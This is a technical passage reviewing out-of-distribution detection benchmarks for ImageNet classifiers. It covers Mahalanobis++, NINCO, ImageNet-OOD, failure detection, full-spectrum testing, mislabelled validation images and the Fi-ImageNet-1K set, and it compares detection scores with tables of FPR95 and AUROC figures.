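### Results since 2025

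The weak results of Mahalanobis on SwinV2 and ConvNeXt were the starting point for Mahalanobis++, the version that scales feature vectors to length one. Müller and Hein worked out how little those lengths should vary. If the features of class $c$ really followed a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$, their lengths would nearly all lie close to

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2}$$

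because random deviations largely average out over the 1,024 dimensions of a SwinV2-B feature vector. In practice the lengths varied far more, both within classes and between them. Images with short feature vectors got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD. The geometry makes this plausible: a short vector cannot be very far from the mean of a class whose vectors are also short, whichever way it points. When Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the vectors of OOD images, detection improved, and when they shortened them it got worse.

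Mahalanobis++ estimates the class means and the covariance from scaled vectors and scales the vectors of test images too, so only a vector's direction matters. The ID images that SwinV2-B wrongly rejected were also spread more evenly, across 728 of the 1,000 classes instead of 634, which suggests that the shared covariance fitted more of the classes reasonably well.

On NINCO, the change lowered FPR95 by an average of 10.9 points across 44 backbones. SwinV2-B went from 58.2% with the plain score to 31.3%. The best result came from a ConvNeXtV2-L, which went from 34.6% to 18.4%, followed by EVA02-L, which went from 22.2% to 18.6%. The average improvement across NINCO and four other sets in the OpenOOD suite was smaller, at 7.6 points. Contamination in the other sets may account for part of that gap, though they also differ from NINCO in difficulty.

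Three of the 44 backbones, a ResNet-50 and two ViTs, gained nothing on the five-set average. The two ViTs were trained with the same augmentation and regularisation recipe as the ViTs that had led in 2023. Their feature lengths were already close to those expected under a Gaussian, so scaling had little to correct and made their results slightly worse.

Better backbones deserve a good part of the credit for progress since 2023. EVA02-L classifies 90.1% of ImageNet images correctly, and with plain MSP it had an FPR95 of 29.0% on NINCO, close to the 27.5% that had required Mahalanobis two years earlier. GEN, a score that measures how spread out the class probabilities are and needs no features, reached 20.3% on it. (For a ConvNeXt-B with the same pretraining and accuracy, the figures in the two papers differ by about one point, so small gaps between them mean little.)

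In the most recent comparison, from 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 scores on EVA02-L and report that its lowest FPR95 on their own, harder test set was 3.8 times its lowest on NINCO. None of their supervised classifiers got below 64.4% on the harder set, so the ratio implies that EVA02-L's lowest FPR95 on NINCO was about 17% or slightly more. This figure can't safely be compared directly with the 18.6% from 2025, because they also removed mislabelled and ambiguous photographs from the ID images. By either figure, the best detectors still accept roughly one NINCO image in six.

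### Limits of the set

Because people picked the classes by hand, partly for difficulty, a mean FPR95 on NINCO does not estimate how often a detector would fail in use. The choice of classes can also affect which score ranks first. On one ViT, ViM was best on the older, contaminated sets, but Mahalanobis was best on NINCO. The two tied at 22.4% on the cleaned subsets of the older sets, so removing the ImageNet objects was evidently not the only reason the order changed.

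The variation between classes gives a rough idea of how much the mean depends on which classes were chosen. For the leading ViT with Mahalanobis, the 64 class values have a standard deviation of about 30 points. The classes are not a random sample, but if they were, the margin of error around the mean of 27.5% would be about 7 points. Another team following the same rules could well have arrived at 22% or 33%. Comparing two detectors on the same classes is less uncertain, provided roughly the same classes are hard for both.

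Individual classes are small as well. They range from 31 images of the horse hoof clam to 176 of the two-toed amphiuma, a salamander, with an average of 92. The ViT accepted 61% of the clams, with a margin of error of about 17 points by the usual formula. Extreme results such as the fur seal's are still reliable, but a ten-point gap between two detectors on a single class usually isn't. Because classes are weighted equally, one clam photograph also affects the mean nearly six times as much as one amphiuma photograph.

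Living things make up 37 of NINCO's 64 classes, counting the two taken directly from iNaturalist, and about 60% of its images. Most are animals, with some plants and two kinds of cyanobacteria. There is good reason to use them, because careful taxonomy makes it easier to prove that a species is outside ImageNet-1K. But that leaves only 27 classes for food, household objects, buildings, scenes and everything else. A result on cuttlefish is little help in judging a detector meant for a warehouse or a road. Bitterwolf and colleagues also added synthetic images, such as plain black frames, to catch some failures that photographs of unfamiliar objects would miss.

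Only NINCO's bagpipe images came from the wider ImageNet collection. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that images from elsewhere may differ from ImageNet's in style as well as content. Careful inspection found no ImageNet objects in the NINCO images, but a detector that correctly rejects one may be responding to its style.

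## Telling a new class from a new style of image

The photographs in most OOD test sets show classes that are not in ImageNet, which is a semantic shift. They often also look different from ImageNet's photographs because they come from other websites, cameras or collections. A change in how images look while their classes stay the same is a covariate shift. A sketch of a sea lion, for example, still shows a sea lion but looks little like the photographs a classifier learned from.

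A detector that scores well by responding to style alone might accept a new animal photographed in the usual way and reject a sketch of a sea lion. According to *COOkeD* (2025), far-OOD sets are easier partly because they combine new classes with a significant covariate shift.

### How ImageNet-OOD keeps the style constant

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to test detectors on new classes with as little change of style as possible. All 31,807 images come from ImageNet-21K, as the ID images do. The authors chose the 637 classes in four steps:

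1. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes, their ancestors and descendants in WordNet, and everything under "organism". This left 5,074 candidates.
2. Comparing every candidate with every ID class would have taken more than five million comparisons. They therefore kept only the 2,874 candidates that share a direct parent with an ID class, as "coffee maker" does with "microwave". They compared 13,831 pairs by looking at sample images, and picked 1,000 classes.
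3. They removed classes that the network might reasonably treat as part of a broader ID category. A network trained only to tell dogs from vehicles may really have learned to tell animals from vehicles, and to such a network a cat is arguably just an unusual-looking animal.
4. They looked at the 1,000 remaining images closest to ImageNet's validation images, as measured by a ResNet-50's features, and removed individual images and whole classes that were too similar.

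The second step relies on the assumption that classes in different branches of WordNet rarely look alike. The overlap between "aqualung" and "scuba diver" is a counterexample that was caught only in the fourth step.

This is a much lighter check than NINCO's, in which every photograph was searched for ImageNet objects. The 1,000 images in the fourth step are only about 3% of the final set. Some images probably still contain incidental objects from ImageNet-1K classes. For example, "fried egg" is one of the 637 classes, fried eggs usually come on plates, and "plate" is an ImageNet-1K class. But ImageNet-OOD has about ten times as many classes as NINCO, with an average of 50 images per class.

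More than half of NINCO's classes are living things, whereas ImageNet-OOD has no animals, so it would not reveal a detector's trouble with fur seals. ImageNet-OOD's published class list does include nine kinds of people, such as nurses and astronauts, and a number of edible plants, so the "organism" rule was not applied completely. The lack of animals also creates a new difference between the ID and OOD images, because about 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes are animals. A detector that gave animals high scores would do better on ImageNet-OOD without being better at recognising new classes.

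### Signs that detectors respond to style

Yang and colleagues first compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes. One set has new classes in a familiar style and the other has familiar classes in new styles. The authors divided each into 100 groups according to how far the images were from their nearest ImageNet neighbours, using a network trained without labels on a different photo collection. They then measured how well a ResNet-50 detector separated each group from ordinary ImageNet images, and fitted a line to each set:

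$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{distance}$$

With the energy score, the 95% interval for $\alpha$ was 0.85 to 0.874 for ImageNet-R and about 0.755 to 0.779 for ImageNet-OOD. The intervals for the two datasets were also clearly separate with ViM and ReAct, but they overlapped with MSP. At a similar distance, the three newer scores flagged a known class in a new style more easily than a new class in a familiar style. This result depends on the distance measure, and a network trained on photographs may underestimate how unusual a cartoon is.

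A photograph of an ostrich, an ImageNet-1K class, illustrates the effect. The ResNet-50 classified it correctly with almost 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it above 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. After a simple zoom, the classifier was still right, with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked the picture above 95.3% of the OOD images. But energy ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. The image may have been chosen because the effect was so large, so it is weak evidence of how often zooming causes such a drop.

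The same paper also tested seven scores on five ResNet-50 networks with random parameters. An untrained network has learned no classes, so it cannot tell known ones from unknown ones, and AUROC should be near 50%, as it was on ImageNet-OOD. On ordinary ImageNet images with artificial corruptions, however, the scores tended to mark blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID, evidently because they responded to low-level image properties.

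It is less clear what this implies about trained networks. The untrained networks tended to treat ImageNet-R as ID, whereas trained networks readily flag it as OOD, so the bias in the untrained networks can't be what causes trained ones to reject cartoons. The check is more useful as evidence about the test set, because the scores showed no obvious difference in style between ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-1K.

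### Gains that disappear on ImageNet-OOD

In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues averaged the AUROC of each of nine scores over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Max-cosine, one of the nine, compares the direction of an image's features with that of the last layer's weights for each class. Another, ASH-B, removes the weaker activations and sets the rest to a single value. The figures in brackets show the difference from MSP in percentage points.

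| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Max-logit | 87.9% (+3.3) | 80.5% (+0.7) |
| Energy | 87.6% (+3.0) | 79.9% (+0.1) |
| Max-cosine | 85.8% (+1.2) | 80.7% (+0.9) |
| ViM | 88.9% (+4.3) | 79.8% (0.0) |
| ASH-B | 90.1% (+5.5) | 79.5% (−0.3) |
| ReAct | 82.7% (−1.9) | 63.4% (−16.4) |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% (−8.6) | 64.8% (−15.0) |
| KNN | 76.0% (−8.6) | 59.3% (−20.5) |

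ViM and ASH-B had the largest gains on OpenImage-O and none on ImageNet-OOD. Among the images on which each score disagreed most with MSP, ViM tended to give low scores to pictures that resemble textures, and ASH-B to pictures containing text. OpenImage-O, which comes from Flickr, appeared to have more of both, which may explain the difference.

This makes style a plausible explanation for the lost gains, but the two sets also contain different subjects, and ImageNet-OOD is harder even for MSP. A test that kept the same new classes and changed only the source of the photographs would be more conclusive. ReAct's poor average may have another cause, because its inventors' recommended settings were used here for all 13 networks and may not suit every one. When Zhang and colleagues tested ReAct on a ResNet-50, it did slightly better than MSP on near-OOD images.

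### Do pretrained transformers change the picture?

Convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K are no longer the strongest backbones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests newer ones on ImageNet-OOD and on Textures, whose close-up patterns look quite different from typical ImageNet photographs. The table gives FPR95, so lower is better.

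| Backbone | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, max-logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, max-logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-S | 79.7% | 80.3% | 67.2% | 57.9% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

On Textures, max-logit beat MSP by 8 to 14 points with every backbone. On ImageNet-OOD, it performed about the same as MSP or slightly worse, except with DINOv2, a very large transformer trained on unlabeled internet images, where it lowered FPR95 by more than 11 points. The earlier pattern therefore extends to some pretrained transformers, but not to DINOv2, the strongest backbone in this group.

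Pretraining data may matter more here than the transformer design. Li and colleagues saw a sudden jump in MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection that ImageNet-OOD's images come from. They think that pretraining on varied data gives a network features it would not need to tell the 1,000 classes apart.

ViM's results on transformers are no more encouraging. With ViTs on ImageNet-OOD, it did little or no better than the plain Mahalanobis score, and sometimes worse, although it did well on Textures with many networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), its FPR95 on a ViT varied widely between test sets, at 30.7% on OpenImage-O, 60.3% on NINCO and 89.6% on SSB-hard. SSB-hard comes from ImageNet-21K, so its style should be familiar, but some of the errors counted there are not real, because many of its images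 show ImageNet objects.

### What the scores measure instead

Li and colleagues argue that the detection scores are flawed as well as the test sets. Feature-based scores measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, and logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Neither directly measures whether the image shows a new class. For example, they trained a small network to recognise only airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had not required features that distinguish cats from dogs, so it gave the two very similar features. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

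To see how much information the features of larger networks contain, the authors trained a linear classifier directly on ID and OOD features. An ordinary detector can't do this because it doesn't have the OOD images in advance. Even with DINOv2's largest model, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points short of perfect, a gap the authors call irreducible error.

That term is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier or one that reads other layers might do better. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that using intermediate layers raised AUROC on every dataset. Its detector, SAID, had the best average for both new classes and changes of style. But the paper treats both as OOD, so a high score on changes of style means that the detector rejects altered images of known classes.

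In their other experiment, which is more relevant to style, Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated ID images from one OOD set, again using information a real detector would lack. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten points on average. But with a small ViT, the directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection clearly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Recognising a new object in an ordinary photograph and recognising an unusual kind of picture therefore seem to depend on different features, at least in that network, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

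Results on driving images are similar. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared backbones trained on ImageNet with foundation models, which learn from much broader data. The ImageNet backbones were competitive at detecting covariate shifts such as fog and rain, but did worse at detecting unfamiliar objects.

### New classes or wrong answers?

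So far, the aim has been to flag new classes. Some researchers think a safety measure should instead accept the images that the classifier gets right and reject those it gets wrong. Under this aim, called failure detection, the detector should reject images of new classes, because no available label would be right, but also a photograph of a husky that the classifier labels a malamute.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that papers on OOD detection usually say they aim to prevent classification errors, but then test something else. It gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. If the classifier sees a breed of ape that was missing from its training data, people can disagree about whether the picture is an outlier, but they can easily check whether the answer "ape" is right. The usual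 test also rewards a detector for accepting ID images that the classifier has misclassified.

Max-logit shows how much the choice of aim matters. In the comparison over 13 networks, it beat MSP by 0.7 points at detecting new classes and lost by 2.8 points at detecting failures, even though ImageNet-OOD images count as OOD in both cases. Yang and colleagues explain the reversal by separating the ID images that the classifier got right from those it got wrong:

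| Probability that | MSP | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|
| A correctly classified ID image outscores an OOD image | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| A misclassified ID image outscores an OOD image | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| A correctly classified ID image outscores a misclassified one | 86.4% | 77.7% |

If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of the ID images, the AUROC for new classes is a weighted average of the first two rows:

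$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{new}} = a\,P(\text{correct} > \text{OOD}) + (1-a)\,P(\text{misclassified} > \text{OOD})$$

With $a = 0.76$, about the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, this gives 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for max-logit. All of max-logit's advantage comes from the misclassified images.

For failure detection, correctly classified images must outscore both the 31,807 OOD images and the roughly 12,000 validation images that such a classifier gets wrong. Weighting the first and third rows by those numbers gives 86.8% for MSP and 83.9% for max-logit. Max-logit accepts more of the ID images that the classifier gets wrong, but it is no better at telling new classes from the images the classifier gets right.

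The reason is that the dog that could belong to either of two similar breeds gets a lower MSP but keeps a high max-logit. Accepting the picture is correct when the aim is to find new classes, but the lower score is more useful for avoiding errors, because the classifier has a good chance of picking the wrong breed.

FPR95 can exaggerate this effect. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares MSP with GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, using a ResNet-50 and four common OOD sets. MSP's FPR95 was 27.5 points worse than GradNorm's when all validation images counted as ID, but 16.6 points better when only correctly classified images did.

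The threshold explains the 44-point swing. If the classifier gets 24% of ID images wrong, a detector that accepts 95% of all ID images must accept at least 19 of every 24 misclassified ones. MSP gives many of these images low scores, so its threshold has to drop a long way, which also lets in OOD images. When the misclassified images are left out, the threshold can be higher.

Zhu and colleagues then tested nine scores on 45 classifiers and eight datasets, four of which contained the known classes, some with corruptions or new styles. They counted an error whenever the detector rejected a correctly classified image or accepted a misclassified one, and found that no score consistently beat MSP by a significant margin. But they counted every image in Places, SUN, Textures and iNaturalist as misclassified, and some of those images were probably classified correctly, given the contamination of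 Places in particular.

Jaeger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on other data, including small photographs, house numbers and microscope images. They measured the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. They trained a ViT on the broad categories of CIFAR-100 but withheld some kinds of object that belonged to those categories. On the withheld kinds, the average error rate was 7.0% with MSP and 15.8% with Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis did better than MSP when a classifier of house numbers received CIFAR-10 photographs, at 4.9% against 5.3%. In general, the specialised OOD scores did best on new classes that were very different from the known ones, and MSP or a close variant was best or nearly best on tests that didn't involve new classes.

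Rounding may even have put MSP at a disadvantage in many published comparisons. At the usual 32-bit precision, a computer can round several very confident predictions to exactly 1, so their order is lost. When Jaeger and colleagues used MSP to separate a CIFAR-10 ViT's right answers from its wrong ones, switching to 64-bit numbers alone raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%.

Detecting new classes still has a use. Yang and colleagues reply that systems which keep learning need to find new categories so they can collect examples of them. Such a system would waste effort collecting a husky that the classifier had mistaken for a malamute, since it already has both labels. Detectors are also harder to compare on failures, because each classifier fails on different images, while the new classes are the same for all of them. Failure detection also depends on the accuracy of ImageNet's own labels,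 because a correct answer to a mislabelled photograph counts as an error.

The aim should therefore depend on what happens to a rejected image. Failure detection is the better test if the image goes to a doctor because the classifier may be wrong, and new-class detection is better if it goes to someone looking for new categories. As a sensible compromise, Jaeger and colleagues suggest leaving misclassified ID images out of new-class tests, so that accepting them doesn't affect a detector's score. By that standard, MSP was slightly ahead of max-logit on ImageNet-OOD, at 86.9% against 86.3%.

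### Full-spectrum testing

In a standard test, all the ID images are ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a detector pays no price for rejecting unusual styles. Full-spectrum testing adds altered images of known classes and counts them as ID. Zhang and colleagues use three sources:

- ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. They sample 10,000 of its images.
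- ImageNet-R, with its paintings, cartoons and other renditions.
- ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs for the same 1,000 classes.

The OOD images stay the same, so any change in AUROC comes from the added ID images. With a ResNet-50, MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and its far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 72.3%. Most other methods also lost more than ten points on the near-OOD group. MOS, Huang and Li's method, which sorts the classes into groups during training, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. It started below MSP but ended above it.

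The best near-OOD result, 69.7%, came from combining AugMix with a score called SHE. Without AugMix, SHE reached only 61.2%. AugMix trains the network on mixtures of distorted copies of each photograph, which should make it less sensitive to distortion.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a person would still call a blurry dog a dog, and that rejecting such images wastes any ability the classifier has to handle them. But the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% in the full-spectrum setting, so a detector scores better by accepting many images that the classifier gets wrong. Someone who wants to catch failures would count an altered image as ID only if the classifier gets it right.

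One measurement by Yang and colleagues avoids this disagreement because it counts rejections only among images that the classifier got right. They set each score's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD images, then counted how many correctly classified images it also rejected.

| Score | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Max-logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
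| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

MSP, max-logit and energy perform similarly on ordinary photographs. On altered ones, MSP keeps far more of the images that the classifier gets right, though it still rejects about half of the correctly classified corrupted images. ViM rejects 85% of them. These rejections are mistakes whether the aim is to find new classes or to prevent errors.

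Full-spectrum tests still have a gap because they change the style of the ID images but not of the OOD ones. To address this, *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes ImageNet-FS-X, which divides the ImageNet classes into known and new ones and divides the altered datasets the same way. Tests can then compare paintings of known classes with paintings of new classes, and a detector that responds only to style should do no better than chance.

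Some applications also need to detect changes of style, such as those caused by a dirty camera lens. A single score doesn't show whether an image is blurred or contains something new, and the two call for different responses. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) therefore treats each corruption and each outside dataset as a separate family and tries to tell the families apart. A noisy image might then be denoised, while an image of an unfamiliar object could go to a person for labelling.

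## Mislabelled images inside ImageNet's own validation set

Some of ImageNet's validation photographs show no ImageNet object, which is the opposite of the fault in the OOD sets. Almost every comparison described so far used the validation photographs to choose the threshold, so errors among them can affect the score on any OOD set, even a clean one.

### How wrong labels got in

The people who checked ImageNet's photographs only had to say whether each one fitted a proposed class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that this is easier than classifying an image, because the checkers don't have to consider other classes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a school bus labelled "passenger car". The label looks plausible to anyone who doesn't know that "school bus" is also a class.

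To fix this, they showed people up to eight candidate classes at once, most of them proposed by a group of six models. They kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it, and had five people judge each of the remaining 24,889 images. This left 3,163 of the 50,000 images without a label. Some of these may still show an ImageNet object, since people could accept only the classes they were offered and had to be 95% sure.

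A year later, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used an algorithm to flag 5,440 validation images whose labels had low probability under a ResNet-50. Five crowdworkers looked at each image, and for 2,916 of them, fewer than three workers saw the labelled class. That gives an error rate of at least about 6%, since nobody checked the unflagged images. For 293 images, most workers saw neither the labelled class nor the one the algorithm suggested.

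These corrections were also uncertain. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) compared several relabelling efforts and found images whose corrected labels differed between them.

### ReImageNet

The most thorough relabelling so far is ReImageNet, from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators first studied the photographs in each class and wrote down what the class actually contained. Then, with suggestions from several models, they drew boxes around every ImageNet object that stood out at first glance.

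They found about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. The published counts divide these 6,036 images into three groups:

- 2,763 show one ImageNet class, but not the one on the label.
- 1,387 show several ImageNet classes, none of them the one on the label.
- 1,886 show no ImageNet class.

Only the 1,886 images are a problem for OOD detection. If a photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, a classifier that predicts "suspension bridge" is marked wrong, but the photograph is still ID because "suspension bridge" is an ImageNet class. The third of validation images that show more than one class are also ID.

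Annotators could also mark an object "Not sure". Rozumnyi and colleagues, from the same research group in Prague, later counted 2,597 images without a class, with 474 marked as showing none and 2,123 as uncertain. Their total probably differs from the earlier count of 1,886 because of later revisions and a different treatment of the uncertain images. The group's earlier relabelling of 625 classes, in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), also left about 5% of images without a correct class.

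None of these totals is a count of OOD images. An uncertain image may show an ImageNet class, and annotators who label what stands out at first glance can leave out a background object that makes an image ID under the strict rule.

### How Fi-ImageNet-1K was built

Rozumnyi and colleagues went through all 2,597 images to find those that are definitely OOD, and made these into a test set called Fi-ImageNet-1K. Their annotators had five kinds of evidence for each image:

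- A description by the language model GPT-5.4, which could choose an ImageNet class or give a more specific name of its own.
- The results of a reverse image search, which could lead to the photograph's source.
- The original ImageNet label.
- The ImageNet classes that another model ranked as most similar to the image.
- The classes to which ReImageNet's annotators had often moved images with the same original label.

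Two annotators independently labelled each image as OOD, ID or ambiguous. To label an image OOD, an annotator had to find no ImageNet object anywhere in it and name what it did show. Labels that matched were accepted. When they differed, a third annotator joined the first two to review the image, and it was labelled ambiguous if the three could not agree.

| ReImageNet's mark | Images | OOD | ID | Ambiguous |
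|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Of the images that ReImageNet's annotators had marked as showing no ImageNet class, 42% turned out to show one. Trained people evidently find these judgements hard, so it would be worthwhile for an outside group to check the 655.

The 655 images show 522 different things. More than half are close relatives of the labelled class, such as a tayra labelled "weasel" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". Others are stranger, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

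The true number of OOD images in the validation set is probably higher. The ambiguous group includes photographs with no recognisable object, some of which may well be OOD. The annotators also didn't re-examine the 47,403 images that already had a class in ReImageNet.

### What 655 images do to FPR95

The 655 images are only 1.3% of the validation set, but they can make up 26% of the ID images a detector rejects when FPR95 is measured. The threshold for FPR95 is set so that the detector rejects 5% of the ID images, or 2,500 out of 50,000. A detector that correctly rejects all 655 can reject only 1,845 of the other 49,345, or 3.7%, so its threshold has to be low enough to accept the remaining 96.3%. The lower threshold may also let in more OOD images, which would raise FPR95.

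In general, if a share $q$ of the supposed ID images is really OOD and the detector rejects a share $r$ of those, the share of real ID images it may reject is

$$\frac{0.05 - q\,r}{1-q}$$

The effect is smaller for today's detectors because they accept most of the 655. The best detector on EVA02-L rejects about 35% of them, or 229 images, so it can reject 4.6% of the remaining images instead of 5%. The effect grows as detectors improve. If the 980 ambiguous images were also OOD, a detector that rejected all of them along with the 655 could reject only 1.8% of the real ID images.

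AUROC does not correct for such errors. If a detector perfectly separated all the other ID images from the OOD images but could not tell the 655 mislabelled ones from the OOD images, its AUROC would be about 99.3%. This matters only on the easiest OOD sets, such as the iNaturalist plants, where EVA02-L already reaches 99.8% with the corrected ID images.

Rozumnyi and colleagues avoid the problem by removing both the 655 and the 980 from the ID side, which leaves 48,365 images.

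### Results for ImageNet classifiers

No supervised classifier does well on Fi-ImageNet-1K. DINOv3-7B, a very large network pretrained without labels, has the lowest FPR95, 64.4%, when combined with a relative version of Mahalanobis++. EVA02-L is next at 65.0%, but the set is so small that this difference is well within sampling error. Each of 30 classifiers was tested with 21 scores, and the table shows the best result for an older backbone and a strong recent one.

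| OOD images | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned subsets of eleven older sets | 51.6% | 12.2% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1K | 80.2% | 65.0% |

Moving from ResNet-50 to EVA02-L lowers FPR95 by more than 42 points on NINCO but only 15 on Fi-ImageNet-1K. A better scoring function doesn't help much either, since plain MSP on EVA02-L already gets an FPR95 of 70.5%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which helped a lot on NINCO, lowered the best FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1K by an average of only 4.7 points across seven matched pairs of networks.

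Mistakes left in the test set are unlikely to explain these results. If 5% of the 655 images were really ID and EVA02-L accepted 95% of those, its FPR95 on the others would still be 63.4%. About 60% of the images would have to be ID for its true FPR95 to match its FPR95 on NINCO.

Supervised classifiers may have a particular handicap here, because a network trained on tayras labelled "weasel" learns to treat tayras as in-distribution. ImageNet's training images were collected in the same way as its validation images, so they probably contain similar mistakes. At the same rate of 1.3%, about 16,000 of the 1.2 million training images would be mislabelled.

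### Naming what lies outside

Vision-language models such as CLIP can classify photographs without using ImageNet's training labels. They represent images and phrases as vectors in the same space, so they can compare a photograph with the names of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues applied the usual kinds of score to those comparisons, and the best of eight models still had an FPR95 of 71.8%. Mistakes learned from ImageNet's training labels therefore can't be the whole explanation.

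These models can also compare an image with the names of things that are not ImageNet classes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, call such names negative labels. Their score is the share of an image's total similarity that falls on the ImageNet names:

$$s_{\text{neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c) + \sum_{m} a(x,\hat t_m)}, \qquad a(x,t) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(x,t)}{\tau}\right)$$

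Here $t_c$ are the vectors for the class names, $\hat t_m$ are those for the negative labels, and $\cos(x,t)$ is the cosine similarity between the image and a name. Rozumnyi and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.01, which turns small differences in similarity into large differences in score.

Suppose a photograph of a tayra has a similarity of 0.30 to "weasel" and 0.33 to "tayra", and ignore all other names. The score is $1/(1+e^{3})$, or about 0.05, and the detector rejects the image. If the only negative label were "stapler", with a similarity of 0.10, the score would be almost exactly 1, and the detector would accept it. (The numbers are invented, but Jiang and colleagues describe about 0.3 as typical for matching pairs in CLIP and 0.1 for others.)

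The method therefore depends heavily on the list of negative labels. Jiang and colleagues took nouns and adjectives from WordNet and kept the 10,000 least similar to the class names, so that ID images would rarely match them. With CLIP, this list gave an FPR95 of 25.4% on Huang and Li's older benchmark of plants, scenes and textures. The list is a poor choice for a tayra, because words chosen for being unlike every class are unlikely to name a close relative of one.

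Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several lists, including 5,000 WordNet words and about 19,600 names they got by asking GPT-5.4 for 20 lookalikes of each ImageNet class. The existing method EOE prompts a language model for 500 plausible outside categories and adds a penalty to the score. The last row of the table uses the correct names of the OOD images, which no real detector would have.

| Negative labels | Fi-ImageNet-1K, SigLIP 2 | Fi-ImageNet-1K, mean of eight models | NINCO, mean of eight models |
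|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet words | 68.9% | 74.6% | 44.9% |
| EOE categories | 64.6% | 70.2% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.4 lookalikes | 51.3% | 58.6% | 50.4% |
| WordNet words and lookalikes | 51.2% | 58.8% | 40.7% |
| Correct names | 6.0% | 13.8% | 5.3% |

The lookalikes work much better than the WordNet words on Fi-ImageNet-1K, but worse on NINCO. They may have had an advantage, because GPT-5.4 suggested names to the annotators who labelled the test images and then supplied the lookalikes.

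When SigLIP 2 is given the correct names, it accepts only 6.0% of the images. The photographs and the model's features therefore both contain enough detail to distinguish most of these objects from ImageNet's classes. The fur seal images in NINCO had led to a similar conclusion, because a network trained with a "fur seal" class recognised nearly all of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem is finding the right vocabulary.

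That is mostly convincing, but the last row of the table makes the problem look easier than it is. It uses only 522 negative labels, all of them relevant, whereas a real detector would need a far longer list to cover whatever might turn up. Each extra label is another that an ID image could match by accident. Increasing the number of lookalikes per class from 20–40 to an average of 74 raised the mean FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1K from about 59% to 60.9%. Making the list longer is therefore unlikely to close the gap.

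Close resemblance to an ImageNet class explains only part of the difficulty. With the vision-language version of MSP, the eight models accepted an average of 83% of the close relatives, such as the tayra, and 76% of the other images, compared with 61% of NINCO images. Even images without a close ImageNet relative are unusually hard, probably because of how they ended up in the set.

### Choosing images because they are hard

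Every image in Fi-ImageNet-1K had passed ImageNet's original check, so the set consists of photographs that people had mistaken for ImageNet objects. ImageNet-O also relied on mistakes, but those of a single ResNet-50.

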